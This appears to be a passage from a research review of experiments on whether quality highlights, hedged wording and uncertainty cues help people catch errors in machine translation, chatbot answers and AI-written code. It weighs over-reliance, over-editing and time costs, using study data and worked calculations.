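The other two Italian groups look more like over-editors. Those with XCOMET highlights changed three times as much text as those without highlights, yet left more major errors. Those with uncertainty highlights left more than twice as many. Much of the extra editing must have either failed to remove errors or introduced new ones. But the researchers did not classify each edit as necessary or unnecessary, as Koponen and colleagues did, and some changes may have improved wording that the annotators had not counted as wrong. The annotators' overall scores, from 0 to 100, did not differ greatly between conditions.

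Which highlights worked best also differed between the two languages. Consensus highlights were associated with the fewest errors in Italian, but with more errors than plain text in Dutch. Uncertainty highlights were associated with the most major errors in Italian and the fewest in Dutch. If the highlights had determined quality, their ranking should have been similar in both languages. With three people per group, differences between translators are a more likely cause.

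### Inserted critical errors

A single serious error may not show in an overall score, so Sarti and colleagues inserted 13 critical errors into the texts. For example, they removed a negation from one Dutch abstract, so that a study that found no significant differences appeared to have found some. Translators without highlights corrected 44% of these errors, compared with 63% for those with consensus highlights and 60% for those with XCOMET or uncertainty highlights.

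The results for individual errors show that the highlights only partly explain which errors translators corrected. The uncertainty highlights marked all 13 errors in both languages, while the other two types marked a little under two-thirds. Yet translators corrected about the same number of errors with each type, and those with uncertainty highlights left 40% uncorrected. Two of the six translators with uncertainty highlights corrected the missing negation, compared with three of the six without highlights.

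Some errors without a highlight show the opposite pattern. In one segment, an incorrect acronym had no consensus highlight in either language. None of the translators who worked without highlights corrected it, but 58% of those given consensus highlights did. The highlights elsewhere may have made those translators more careful, or those translators may have been better at spotting such errors.

A missing highlight may also have led some translators to overlook an error. The researchers had added a phrase to one segment, and XCOMET failed to mark it. All six translators without highlights removed the phrase, but only three of the six with XCOMET highlights did. This is consistent with automation bias, but one error and twelve translators are too few to establish it.

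Van Tellingen and colleagues controlled better for individual differences by having every translator work in every condition. Eight professionals each edited eight 200-word texts translated from English into Dutch, half of them news and half biomedical. They edited two texts without highlights and two with XCOMET highlights. In two more, the highlights marked words that a language model called xTower had changed when it rewrote the translation. The last two had the same kind of highlights, plus xTower's rewording as a suggested correction. The researchers rotated the conditions among the texts and told the translators to make only the changes needed for publication.

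They found no significant difference between the conditions in speed, keystrokes or overall quality. Eight people are too few to rule out moderate effects, and one translator made all the quality judgements. But the conditions did differ in how many critical errors people corrected:

| Condition | Critical errors corrected | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 20 of 32 | 62.5% |
| XCOMET highlights | 29 of 32 | 90.6% |
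| xTower highlights | 29 of 32 | 90.6% |
| xTower highlights and suggestions | 27 of 32 | 84.4% |

The counts in this table are based on the study's design. Each text had two critical errors, and eight people edited two texts in each condition, making 32 errors per condition and 128 in all. The paper gives the same percentages but prints counts of 80, 125, 125 and 121, and reports that 3 of 128 errors were missed with each type of highlight. Those counts don't match the percentages, since 125 of 128 would be 98%. The percentages are more likely to be right, because each one equals a whole number of errors out of 32. They also imply that translators corrected 82% of the errors overall, close to the paper's separate figures of 79% for news and 83% for biomedical texts.

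The gap between 20 and 29 is the clearest benefit in either experiment. If the 32 results in each condition were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time. They aren't fully independent, though, because the same eight people and 16 errors recur throughout.

The researchers' method makes highlights look more useful than they would be in practice. XCOMET marked only 11 of the 16 inserted errors and xTower only 10. The researchers highlighted the rest by hand, so translators who were shown highlights saw every critical error marked. In the xTower conditions, the added highlights may also have stood out more than the others, because the researchers tagged them as major errors, which the software normally showed in orange, while all of xTower's own highlights were yellow.

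For a rough calculation, suppose that translators correct 90.6% of highlighted errors and handle unhighlighted ones as well as they would in plain text. With XCOMET's real highlights, they would correct about 82% of all errors, compared with 91% if every error were highlighted. If the highlights distracted them so much that they missed every unhighlighted error, they would correct 62%, which is no better than with no highlights. The benefit therefore depends on how carefully people read the unhighlighted text, which this experiment could not measure for critical errors.

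### Errors that have no highlight

In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had professional translators mark errors in German translations without correcting them. Some translators started from plain text. Others started from text in which a GPT-4 system had already marked possible errors, and they could keep, change or delete its marks.

The researchers corrupted some translations and left the corrupted words unmarked. In one, "the meeting again yesterday" became "the meeting squirrels are never". People who saw the system's marks on other words found the corrupted words 71% of the time, compared with 56% for people who started from plain text, so the marks did not stop them from reading the rest. But they gave the corrupted version a lower score than the original in only 76% of cases, compared with 86% for the others. Nonsense like this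 is also easier to notice than a wrong weekday in a fluent sentence.

In the same experiment, people who started with the system's marks ended up with 1.6 marked errors per segment, while those who started from plain text marked 0.5. This raises the question of provoked edits in another form. The marks may have led people to real errors that the others missed, or people may have kept marks on acceptable text because deleting them took effort. Those who started with marks spent slightly less time on each segment, 52 seconds instead of 58. They still rejected some of the system's marks, keeping 84% just before a corrupted translation and 73% just after it.

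Highlights may help most with errors that are easy to overlook. In *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting* (2023), 40 bilingual crowd workers looked for errors in English translations of Portuguese texts. Some errors reversed the meaning by changing a word or two, such as "benefits" to "harms". Others were more obvious, such as a whole phrase with no counterpart in the original. Workers who saw highlights found significantly more of the reversals. They did not find significantly more of the obvious errors, and the share of their error reports that were correct was not significantly higher.

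These highlights marked the matching phrases in both languages, so people could see which words to compare. In the Thursday sentence, they would mark both "Dienstag" and "Thursday". Many experiments mark only the translation, which leaves the reviewer to find the corresponding words in the source.

### Suggested corrections

A suggested correction shows the reviewer a possible fix as well as where the error may be. In van Tellingen and colleagues' software, translators saw the suggestion when they held the mouse over a highlight, and could click to insert it. They accepted 49% of the suggestions on average, with individual rates ranging from 27% to 77%. They accepted 60% in biomedical texts and 37% in news, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

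xTower often proposed a different wording for an acceptable phrase, and the translators had instructions to make only necessary changes, so a rejected suggestion could be correct and an accepted one could be unnecessary. If the software offers "starts" for "begins", the reviewer can make a preferential edit with one click. This raises HTER by the same 0.1 as typing the word would, but a keystroke log doesn't record it. Researchers would have to classify accepted suggestions as necessary or preferential to find out whether suggestions increase over-editing.

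The suggestions did not measurably reduce time or typing, although six of the eight translators thought they had worked faster. The translators corrected two fewer critical errors with highlights and suggestions than with highlights alone, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Suggestions may still help reviewers dismiss false alarms. If "begins" is only highlighted, the reviewer has to work out what might be wrong with it. If "starts" appears beside it, the reviewer can see that the issue is only one of preference and ignore it. But a hurried reviewer might also accept a plausible but wrong suggestion, such as "Wednesday" for "Thursday", without looking at the German. Van Tellingen and colleagues did not test how often people accept incorrect suggestions.

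### Why accuracy alone does not decide usefulness

The consensus highlights, which came from professionals' own edits, did not make translators consistently faster. Dutch translations edited with these highlights had more remaining errors than those edited without highlights. These results suggest that inaccuracy was not the main problem with highlighting. Sarti and colleagues conclude that making highlights more accurate may not be enough to make them useful in practice.

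Part of the difficulty is that translators disagree about what to change. The consensus highlights, which were based on the agreement of some professionals, poorly predicted the edits of other professionals who had not seen them. F1 was between 12% and 39%, depending on the language and type of text. An F1 of 80% may be achievable against a single reference translation, but no set of highlights could match the edits of several translators who would each change different words.

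F1 also depends on the base rate. The cue in the earlier worked example would have an F1 of 59% if one item in ten were faulty, but 24% if one in fifty were. To reach an F1 of 80% with the same recall, it could flag at most 2.2% of good items in the first case and 0.4% in the second. A fixed F1 target therefore becomes harder to meet as translation improves and faults become rarer.

Agreement with human edits did not predict how people judged the highlights either. In van Tellingen and colleagues' experiment, XCOMET's highlights matched the translators' edits better than xTower's did, but the translators rated xTower's as more accurate. XCOMET sometimes marked only part of a word, which made it hard to see what the problem was.

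What people do with unmarked text matters more for speed. The translators in both experiments with a plain-text condition had to deliver a complete edited text, and nobody told them they could skip sentences without highlights. If they read everything anyway, highlights could save only the time spent searching within a sentence, and each false alarm added something to inspect. The translators in Van Tellingen and colleagues' experiment left about half of the highlighted passages unchanged. In terms of the expected-cost rule, highlights did little to reduce c, the time a check takes, but they seem to have raised d, the chance that it succeeds.

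Highlights can be worthwhile even if they don't speed up editing. Each condition in van Tellingen and colleagues' experiment covered 3,200 words, which took about three hours to edit at the translators' average pace. The translators corrected nine more critical errors with highlights than without. If each missed error wastes 10 minutes, as in the worked example, those corrections save 90 minutes. But the researchers had inserted one critical error in every 100 words. In a translation of the same length with one per 1,000 words, the same proportional improvement would save about nine minutes, and spending a few seconds on each false alarm could use up that time.

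## Experiments with confidence cues on answers and code

The findings from translation may not carry over to answers and code, because the checks differ in how long they take and how likely they are to succeed. A post-editor can check any sentence against the source text beside it. Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer to a medical question has to look for evidence elsewhere or already know the subject. Programmers are better placed because they can run the code to see whether it works.

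Most of the experiments measure whether people accept an answer. Fewer measure how long people take or whether they look anything up, and only the experiment on code counts edits. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts earlier experiments by whether they measured scepticism, verification or reliance, and not all of them measured whether people checked.

If people accept fewer wrong answers after seeing a cue, they may be rejecting more answers overall, including right ones. To rule this out, researchers also need to measure how many right answers people reject or recheck, and how much time they spend.

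Many of these experiments also set the error rate at 50%. At that rate, almost every answer is worth checking, so a cue that makes people doubt everything can look useful. The same cue could do more harm than good on output that is nearly always right.

### Confident wording and the choice to look something up

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested how people respond to the phrases that introduce an answer. For each of three languages (French, German and Japanese), they recruited 45 people who were bilingual in that language and English. Each person saw 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in their other language. Below each question, they saw only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "It is most likely". They chose whether to use the AI's response or look up the answer themselves later.

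When the reply began with a strong expression of confidence, such as "I am confident that it is", people chose to use it 65% of the time on average. The rate was 66% in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. People were also more willing to use a hedged reply in Japanese than in English. Hedges are more common in Japanese, so readers may give them less weight.

People relied even more on plain replies with no expression of confidence than on confident ones. They may therefore read a missing hedge as a sign that the answer is reliable, even if nobody intended it as one.

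Small differences in wording may also affect reliance. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports the share of people who relied on an answer after each of many English phrases, including 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. With so few judgements, chance could explain the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure", but not the one between "not sure" and "certain".

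To find out how often confident wording would mislead people, Rathi and colleagues had three language models answer about 7,500 exam questions in each language and state their confidence. They then calculated

over-reliance risk = share of confident replies that people use × share of confident replies that are wrong

For GPT-4o, this risk is 7.5% in English (66.3% × 11.3%) and 11.7% in Japanese (78.9% × 14.9%). For the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it ranges from 25% in English to 55% in Japanese. These models date from 2024.

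The wording of Llama 3.1 8B, the weaker model, was almost useless as a cue to whether its answers were correct. The model got about 69% of the Japanese questions wrong overall and 70% of those it answered confidently. GPT-4o's wording was more informative, since the model got about 19% of the English questions wrong overall but only 11% of those it answered confidently.

The risk figures are estimates, because people in the experiment never saw the answers, so nobody accepted a wrong one or had a chance to recognise an error. The figures also combine error rates from exam questions with reliance rates from geography questions. Using a confident reply without checking it can be the better choice if a mistake does little harm. The experiment did not measure how long a check would take, and choosing to look something up "later" took no effort.

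### Hedges in medical answers

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 crowdworkers eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people could not answer from memory. One group had no AI help. The others saw answers, with links to sources, and were told that an AI search engine had produced them. All participants could use any resources they liked, so those who saw the AI answers could check them. The researchers had taken the answers from Microsoft's Copilot, choosing four that were right and four that were wrong.

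In two of the groups, half the answers began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

| Group | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Minutes per question |
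|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 67% | 12% | 2.13 |
| First-person hedges | 52% | 10% | 2.10 |
| Impersonal hedges | 60% | 11% | 2.03 |

First-person hedges significantly raised the share of correct final answers, from 64% to 73%. In an exploratory analysis, people accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. Impersonal hedges had a weaker effect that was not significant. Neither kind significantly changed the average time per question.

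The hedges were placed at random, so they gave no indication of which answers were right. They probably improved people's accuracy by prompting them to check. In the first-person group, people said they had searched the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others.

Hedging looks less helpful when hedged and unhedged answers are compared within a group, especially the group shown impersonal hedges. People in that group accepted 52% of the hedged wrong answers and 67% of the unhedged ones. But they also rejected 17% of the hedged right answers, compared with 5% of the unhedged ones, and spent 23 seconds longer on each hedged answer. Much of the reduction in over-reliance therefore came from people doubting hedged answers whether they were right or wrong.

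Whether the hedges are worthwhile depends on how often the answers are wrong. Suppose people see 100 answers with impersonal hedges and respond as they did in the experiment. If half the answers are wrong, the hedges lead people to accept about 8 fewer wrong answers and reject about 6 more right ones. If only 10 are wrong, people accept 1 or 2 fewer wrong answers and reject 10 or 11 more right ones. Either way, they spend an extra 39 minutes. A system that hedged mainly when it was wrong would do better. People might also take less notice of hedges from a system that was usually right.

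Even with hedges, people who used AI did worse than those who worked without it. The group without AI got 74% of the questions right and took only 1.57 minutes on each. They were wrong more often on questions the AI got right, but avoided many of its errors. With a more accurate system, the groups with AI could easily outperform the group without it.

Kim and colleagues also found that participants in the three AI groups reported basing 64% to 72% of their answers on the linked sources but clicked a link for only 31% to 35% of the questions. Some may have counted reading a link's title as using the source. Studies that rely on self-reports may therefore overstate how much people check.

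### Hedges that match the model's confidence

Experiments that add hedges at random show how people react to wording, but developers would want the wording to reflect how likely the answer is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with the confidence readers inferred from the text.

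For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured a model's confidence as the probability it assigned to the option it chose. The 301 participants never saw this probability. Each participant read 40 answers with their explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

The researchers then asked two things about both sets of confidence ratings. One was how well they matched the actual success rate. To measure this, they sorted the answers into bands by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

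calibration error = sum over bands of (share of answers in the band × |average confidence − share correct|)

For example, people might give half of the answers an average confidence of 90% and the other half an average of 60%. If 60% of the first half and 50% of the second half were right, the calibration error would be 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 10, or 20 percentage points.

The other measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.59 to 0.60. The explanations therefore gave readers little of the information the models had about which answers were wrong. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the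 models were right.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Reviewers may therefore treat an answer's length as a sign of quality, although length did not indicate quality here.

In a second set of experiments, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence rose with the strength of the wording. Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's own confidence by keeping only the judgements where the two happened to match. In this subset, people's ratings were closer to the true success rates and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

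Yet their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Overall, people agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Most of them lacked the knowledge to correct an error, even when they had good reason to suspect one. In the expected-cost rule, the wording gave them a better idea of p, the chance of an error, but d, the chance of fixing it, remained very low. Kim and colleagues' participants could search the internet, which may explain why even random hedges helped them.

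Nobody in these experiments used a system whose hedges consistently matched its confidence. People who used one for weeks might learn to trust the wording more, or they might stop noticing it. Such systems are becoming easier to build. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for rewriting hedges to match the chance that an answer is right.

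In *Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty*, Xu, Song and Lee (2025) had 156 people play the word-guessing game Codenames with advice from a language model. Advice that expressed medium uncertainty led to greater trust and satisfaction and better performance than advice that expressed high or low uncertainty. This held whether or not the advice was accurate, so the benefit seems to have come from the tone of the advice rather than from information about which suggestions were wrong. Playing a word game is very different from reviewing a document, where one missed error may matter more than overall satisfaction.

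### Marking the doubtful part of an answer

A hedge at the start of an answer leaves the reader to work out which part is doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more specific cues work better. They gave 192 people eight yes-or-no medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, four right and four wrong. All participants had a degree and none worked in medicine. They could follow links in the answer or use a search panel beside it.

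All four groups saw the same answers. One group saw no cue, a second saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, and a third saw a diagram of the argument with a score for each step. The fourth saw individual words shaded red, with darker shades for words the model had given a lower probability.

| Cue | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 17% |
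| Score for the whole answer | 55% | 23% |
| Score for each step | 52% | 18% |
| Shaded words | 57% | 11% |

None of the cues reduced the number of wrong answers that people accepted. Shaded words significantly increased how often people agreed with the AI, from 67% to 73%. People agreed more with both right and wrong answers, so they trusted the AI more but were no better at telling the two apart. Shading only a few words may have made the rest of the answer look sound. The group shown a single score did slightly worse on both measures than the group without a cue, although its overall agreement rate did not differ significantly.

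The cues did not significantly affect accuracy or time, but the scores for each step changed how people checked. People who saw these scores searched the web for 25% of answers, compared with 34% in the group without a cue, and clicked fewer links. They searched for 16% of the right answers and 34% of the wrong ones, a significant difference that did not appear in the group without a cue. The step scores may therefore have prevented some unnecessary searches. Since people took about as long as those without a cue, they may have spent the saved time reading the diagram.

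More accurate cues might have produced better results. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately did not select answers with good uncertainty estimates, because they wanted to reflect current practice, in which models are often overconfident when they are wrong. The three cues also came from different methods of estimating uncertainty, so the experiment compares three realistic designs and doesn't isolate the effect of how specific a cue is.

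Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, found that highlighting uncertain words reduced over-reliance on AI advice. Their 400 participants answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question first on their own, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. Some saw the plain advice, while others saw it with uncertain words highlighted, with a general disclaimer that they should verify it, or with the final answer removed so that they had to work it out from the reasoning.

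On the logic questions, people shown highlights were significantly less likely to follow wrong advice. They also followed right advice less often, but this drop was not significant. The ratio between the two rates, which measures whether people follow right advice more readily than wrong advice, improved, but not significantly. On the bean questions, people shown highlights were significantly less likely to adopt good advice in full. The highlights thus seem to have reduced over-reliance mainly by making people more doubtful of all advice.

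Leaving out the final answer had a similar effect on the logic questions, and people took significantly longer. The disclaimer was the only cue that improved the ratio, and only on the logic questions. This resembles Kim and colleagues' result with random hedges. A disclaimer may prompt people to think the problem through again, even though it does not indicate which advice is wrong. A logic question contains everything they need to do so, whereas nobody can verify a count of beans from a photograph. The disclaimer's advantage may not last, since each person saw it only a few times and might ignore it after seeing it a hundred times.

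None of the cues significantly changed how many logic questions people got right. Averaged over all groups, accuracy rose from 36% before the AI's advice to 46% after it. It would have reached 62% if people had always chosen the right answer when either they or the AI had it.

Highlights can direct attention to a particular fact when that fact is easy to query. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) describes an AI search tool that gave a large car an implausibly small cargo space because it used the figure with the seats up. People seldom asked a follow-up question about this figure without highlights, but were more likely to when a colour marked it as uncertain. However, they rated the search experience lower with highlights. The average rating was 4.2 without them, 3.9 when the tool marked only low-confidence figures, and 3.7 when it also marked high-confidence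 ones.

*HoT* (2025) tested highlights that mark supporting evidence. A language model highlighted the facts it had used from a question and the places in its answer where it used them. Sixty-three students each judged whether ten answers to arithmetic or reading questions were correct. They averaged 47 seconds per answer with highlights, nearly 25% less than without.

The highlights also made students more likely to accept an answer. With highlights, they accepted 84% of the right answers but also 45% of the wrong ones. Some of the time they saved may therefore have come from checking less carefully. Highlights that connect a claim to its evidence can make checking faster, but they can also make a wrong answer look well supported.

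### Highlights in code

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested highlights on a task where people edited the output. Thirty programmers at a technology company each corrected three short programs written by OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model. All three contained errors. The programmers had ten minutes for each program and could run the code and a set of automatic tests.

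Each programmer worked once without highlights and once with each of two kinds of highlights. The first kind marked tokens (words, symbols or parts of words) to which Codex had given a low probability. The second marked tokens that people were likely to edit. To predict these, the researchers had asked other programmers to correct the same programs and marked whatever at least four out of six had changed. These edit-based highlights resemble the consensus highlights that Sarti and colleagues made from translators' changes.

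The two kinds of highlights marked about the same amount of code but in different places. In a program that converts numbers to base 7, the only edit-based highlight was on an extra "0" that caused the main error. The probability highlights marked correct words such as "if" and "return". As in translation, a low probability may mean only that several continuations would work.

| Measure | No highlights | Probability highlights | Edit-based highlights |
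|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per program | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Keystrokes | 280 | 238 | 210 |
| Automatic tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Programmers who ranked it first | 9 | 8 | 13 |

Programmers were significantly faster with edit-based highlights than with probability highlights. They were also faster than with no highlights, but that difference was not quite significant (p = 0.066). They added significantly fewer characters with edit-based highlights than with no highlights. Probability highlights had no clear benefit on any measure.

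The time limit probably hid part of the difference. About 70% of programmers ran out of time without highlights or with probability highlights, compared with 44% when they had edit-based highlights. The time limit also lowered the share of tests passed, which did not differ significantly between conditions. The experiment is therefore better evidence that good highlights reduce effort than that they help people find more errors.

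Vasconcelos and colleagues also checked whether the highlights caused edits, using the same comparison that Sarti and colleagues later made in translation. Programmers changed 65% of the tokens with edit-based highlights, while other programmers changed 47% of the same tokens when they weren't highlighted. So people often changed this code anyway, but highlighting it increased the rate. Because most of these tokens were part of real errors, the extra changes were probably useful.

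Probability highlights hardly affected what programmers changed. They edited 26% of the marked tokens when the highlights were visible and 23% of the same tokens when they were not. False alarms on correct code thus led to few extra edits, and the increase was much smaller than among Sarti and colleagues' Italian translators. A programmer has less reason to replace a correct "if" than a translator has to replace an acceptable verb, and can run the tests to see whether a change helped.

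The highlights don't seem to have stopped programmers from correcting unmarked code. According to the published averages, edit-based highlights covered about 23% of tokens, and programmers left 87% of the unhighlighted tokens unchanged. A rough calculation suggests they left the same share of those tokens unchanged when they saw no highlights. The averages come from slightly different mixes of programs, so this comparison can't rule out a small effect.

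The results for the base 7 program did hint at over-reliance. Deleting the highlighted "0" made the program pass all the tests, but it still handled a rare case wrongly. Three of the nine programmers with edit-based highlights submitted this incomplete correction, as did two of the eleven without highlights and three of the ten with probability highlights. Those with edit-based highlights submitted it after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 without highlights and 9.1 with probability highlights. With so few people, these results show only that over-reliance is possible.

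Edit-based highlights reduced effort more clearly than the word highlights in the translation experiments. They may have been more accurate because they drew on corrections other programmers had already made to the same three programs. A working tool would have to predict edits in code that nobody has corrected yet. Another possible reason is that programmers can stop when the tests pass, while the translators probably read the whole text. If so, highlights save more time when people have an independent way to tell that they are finished.

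Programmers rated the usefulness of the edit-based highlights at 3.9 on a seven-point scale, close to neutral, and the probability highlights at 2.9. The overall rankings are less informative, because each programmer used the three versions on different programs and several judged the versions by the quality of the code.

### Experts and novices

These experiments provide little evidence about whether experts use cues differently from other people. Villavicencio and colleagues excluded people with medical jobs, and Kim and colleagues chose questions that lay people could not answer unaided. Vasconcelos and colleagues studied programmers, half of whom had more than five years of experience with Python and four of whom had less than one, but reported their main results for the group as a whole.

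Steyvers and colleagues compared participants by expertise, based on how well the participants expected to do on each topic. On the questions that GPT-3.5 had answered, people who expected to get more than half right were no better calibrated than the others (calibration errors of 28.9 and 29.2 percentage points). They were slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUC of 0.600 and 0.579), but there was no good evidence that this difference was real.

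However, self-rated knowledge is a weak measure of expertise. People who think they know physics may be mistaken, and the researchers drew their participants from the general public. A doctor reading the same medical answers could recognise some errors immediately and would know where to check the rest. Cues might help the doctor more than a lay reader, because the doctor can act on a warning. They might also help the doctor less, because the doctor would have noticed the error anyway. To find out, researchers would have to show doctors and lay people the same answers with and without cues, and record what each group accepted, what they looked up and how long they took.

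## Records from working projects

A working project produces thousands of sentences for a client or user who is waiting for them, and no researcher planted the errors. Its records can show how well quality estimation (QE) works on real output, which sentences are delivered unread, and how long reviews take. They are weaker evidence of how a cue affects reviewers, because everyone on the project usually sees the same cues.

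### Did the editors override the scores?

*Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden, 2026) analyses the records of a project that translated 6,193 sentences from English Wikipedia articles into French. Two native French speakers post-edited the machine translations. For each sentence, the software showed nine candidate translations, each with the name of the system that produced it and a CometKiwi quality score. The editors picked a candidate and corrected it, sometimes borrowing wording from the others. The original project paper, *A French Version of the OLDI Seed Corpus* (Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden, 2025), adds that the software listed the candidates from highest to lowest score.

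The table compares the scores of five of the nine with the final text. The edit rate, a percentage calculated like HTER, compares each system's translations with the final versions. Ranks run from 1 (the highest score) to 9.

| System | Edit rate | Average displayed rank | Sentences where it ranked first, including ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.4% | 4.27 | 23.5% |
| MADLAD-400-3B | 26.7% | 4.13 | 21.4% |
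| Llama 4 Scout, whole documents, no guidelines | 26.7% | 4.12 | 14.6% |
| NLLB-3.3B | 27.7% | 4.12 | 19.6% |
| OPUS-MT | 31.8% | 5.47 | 15.4% |

DeepSeek-R1, a general-purpose language model, had less than half the edit rate of any other system but came only fifth by average displayed rank. Marmonier and colleagues infer that the editors often overrode the scores.

The average ranks are weak support for this. Seven of the nine candidates averaged between 4.12 and 4.44, so fifth place was nearly tied with first. DeepSeek-R1 also had the top score more often than any other system. It refused to translate 165 sentences from documents about religion, racism or politics. The researchers left these out of the edit rates, but the displayed ranks cover all 6,193 sentences. If the missing translations ranked last, leaving them out would improve DeepSeek-R1's average to about 4.14, almost level with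 the leaders.

The project's logs provide better evidence. The editors found DeepSeek-R1's translation perfect for 2,503 sentences, but it scored highest for only 1,457. So for at least 1,046 sentences, they accepted a translation that scored lower than another candidate. The true number is probably larger, since they are unlikely to have accepted all 1,457 of DeepSeek-R1's top-scoring translations unchanged.

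The editors often departed from the scores, but the scores may still have influenced them. They might have chosen DeepSeek-R1 even more often without scores, but nobody did the same work without scores for comparison. They may also have used the system's name as a cue. The researchers seem to have done at least some of the editing themselves, and they write that DeepSeek-R1's knowledge of obscure terms consistently impressed them, which might lead an editor to go straight to its candidate.

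The editors' choices also affect the measure of quality. An editor who starts from DeepSeek-R1's wording will usually finish with a text close to it, which lowers DeepSeek-R1's edit rate and raises the other systems' rates. Marmonier and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the comparison is still meaningful because the editors saw all nine candidates and borrowed from several. In the 2025 paper, they also scored the translations with MetricX, which estimated quality without using the final text. With the refused sentences excluded, DeepSeek-R1's MetricX score was level with those of three other systems. Either MetricX undervalued DeepSeek-R1's terminology or the edit rates exaggerate its lead.

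*Evaluative Judgement in Teaching AI-based Translation* (Dogru, 2026) describes classroom projects in which each student chose one of four machine translations to post-edit. The students had automatic scores showing how similar each machine translation was to their own. In the 22 projects with a written report, students chose the top-scoring system 12 times, compared with the five or six expected by chance. This doesn't prove that the scores influenced them, because the better translation may have both scored higher and appealed more to the students. They also had to justify their choice in assessed work, which may have encouraged them to look beyond the scores.

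### Quality estimation on the strongest systems

Marmonier and colleagues also tested how well CometKiwi's scores predicted quality within each system's output. They used Kendall's tau, which looks at every possible pair of sentences. Leaving ties aside,

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

A tau of 1 means that the scores rank the sentences exactly as the final quality measure does, and 0 means no relationship. The quality measure was COMET, which compares a translation with the final text. Tau was 0.53 for OPUS-MT, one of the weakest systems, and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1, the strongest. The scores therefore put about three-quarters of pairs of sentences in the right order for OPUS-MT, but only two-thirds for DeepSeek-R1. Guessing would get half right.

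Both figures are probably too high, because COMET and CometKiwi share a base model and some of their training data. When the researchers measured quality by edit rate instead, MetricX's scores had an average tau of only 0.20 for the specialised translation systems and 0.15 for the language models.

Part of the drop may have occurred because the editors needed to change nothing in about 40% of DeepSeek-R1's translations, and an estimator can't usefully rank sentences that are all equally good. But the editors also noticed that CometKiwi was insensitive to wrong terminology and gave higher scores for trivial features such as the type of hyphen or apostrophe. These faults matter more as output improves, because a weak system's mistakes often show in the grammar, whereas a plausible but wrong technical term may be visible only to someone who knows the subject.

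Garland and Berger (2026), in *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems*, found the same pattern using errors that annotators had marked, so post-editors' choices could not have produced it. They used AUC to measure how well the scores separate faulty segments from error-free ones. On Chinese-to-English translations from a 2023 competition, CometKiwi's AUC was 0.794 for the weakest of three systems and 0.657 for the strongest. For English to German, it was 0.808 and 0.715.

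Unlike tau, AUC ignores the order of sentences within the error-free group, so a large number of perfect translations can't explain the drop. The strongest systems' errors may be milder and so harder to detect, but Garland and Berger obtained very similar results when they stopped counting segments with only a few minor errors.

Suppose that the scores of faulty and error-free sentences follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the cut-off flags 10% of the error-free sentences. Roughly estimated, the cue would then flag about 45% of the faulty sentences for a reviewer with an AUC of 0.794, and about 24% with an AUC of 0.657.

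If 20 of 1,000 sentences are faulty, as with the better system in the earlier worked example, the weaker cue would catch about 5 and miss 15. A green flag would lower the chance of an error from 2% to only 1.7%, compared with 0.45% in that example. People who review very good output may still be right to skip sentences, but mainly because errors are rare and only slightly because of the green flag.

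### Sentences that skip human review

Translation providers can also use QE before any reviewer sees the text. The software scores each segment and uses a threshold to select which go to a post-editor and which go out unedited, with any errors the software missed.

Companies were doing this by 2021. *Auto MT Quality Prediction Solution and Best Practices* (Jin and Xiao, 2021) describes how the software company VMware identified "golden MT" and used it without human post-editing. The session description, the company's own account, claims "high accuracy" but gives no error rate. *Deploying MT Quality Estimation on a large scale* (Tamchyna, 2021) describes how the vendor Memsource built QE into its translation management software.

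In *Practical Perspectives on Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, Zhou, Chelba and Li (2020) trained a classifier to decide whether a machine-translated sentence was adequate without editing, and evaluated it in a test rather than a live service. With the threshold set so that 90% of the sentences it passed were adequate, the classifier passed 50% to 60% of all the adequate sentences. They expected this to reduce post-editing significantly for a system that translates 75% to 80% of sentences correctly.

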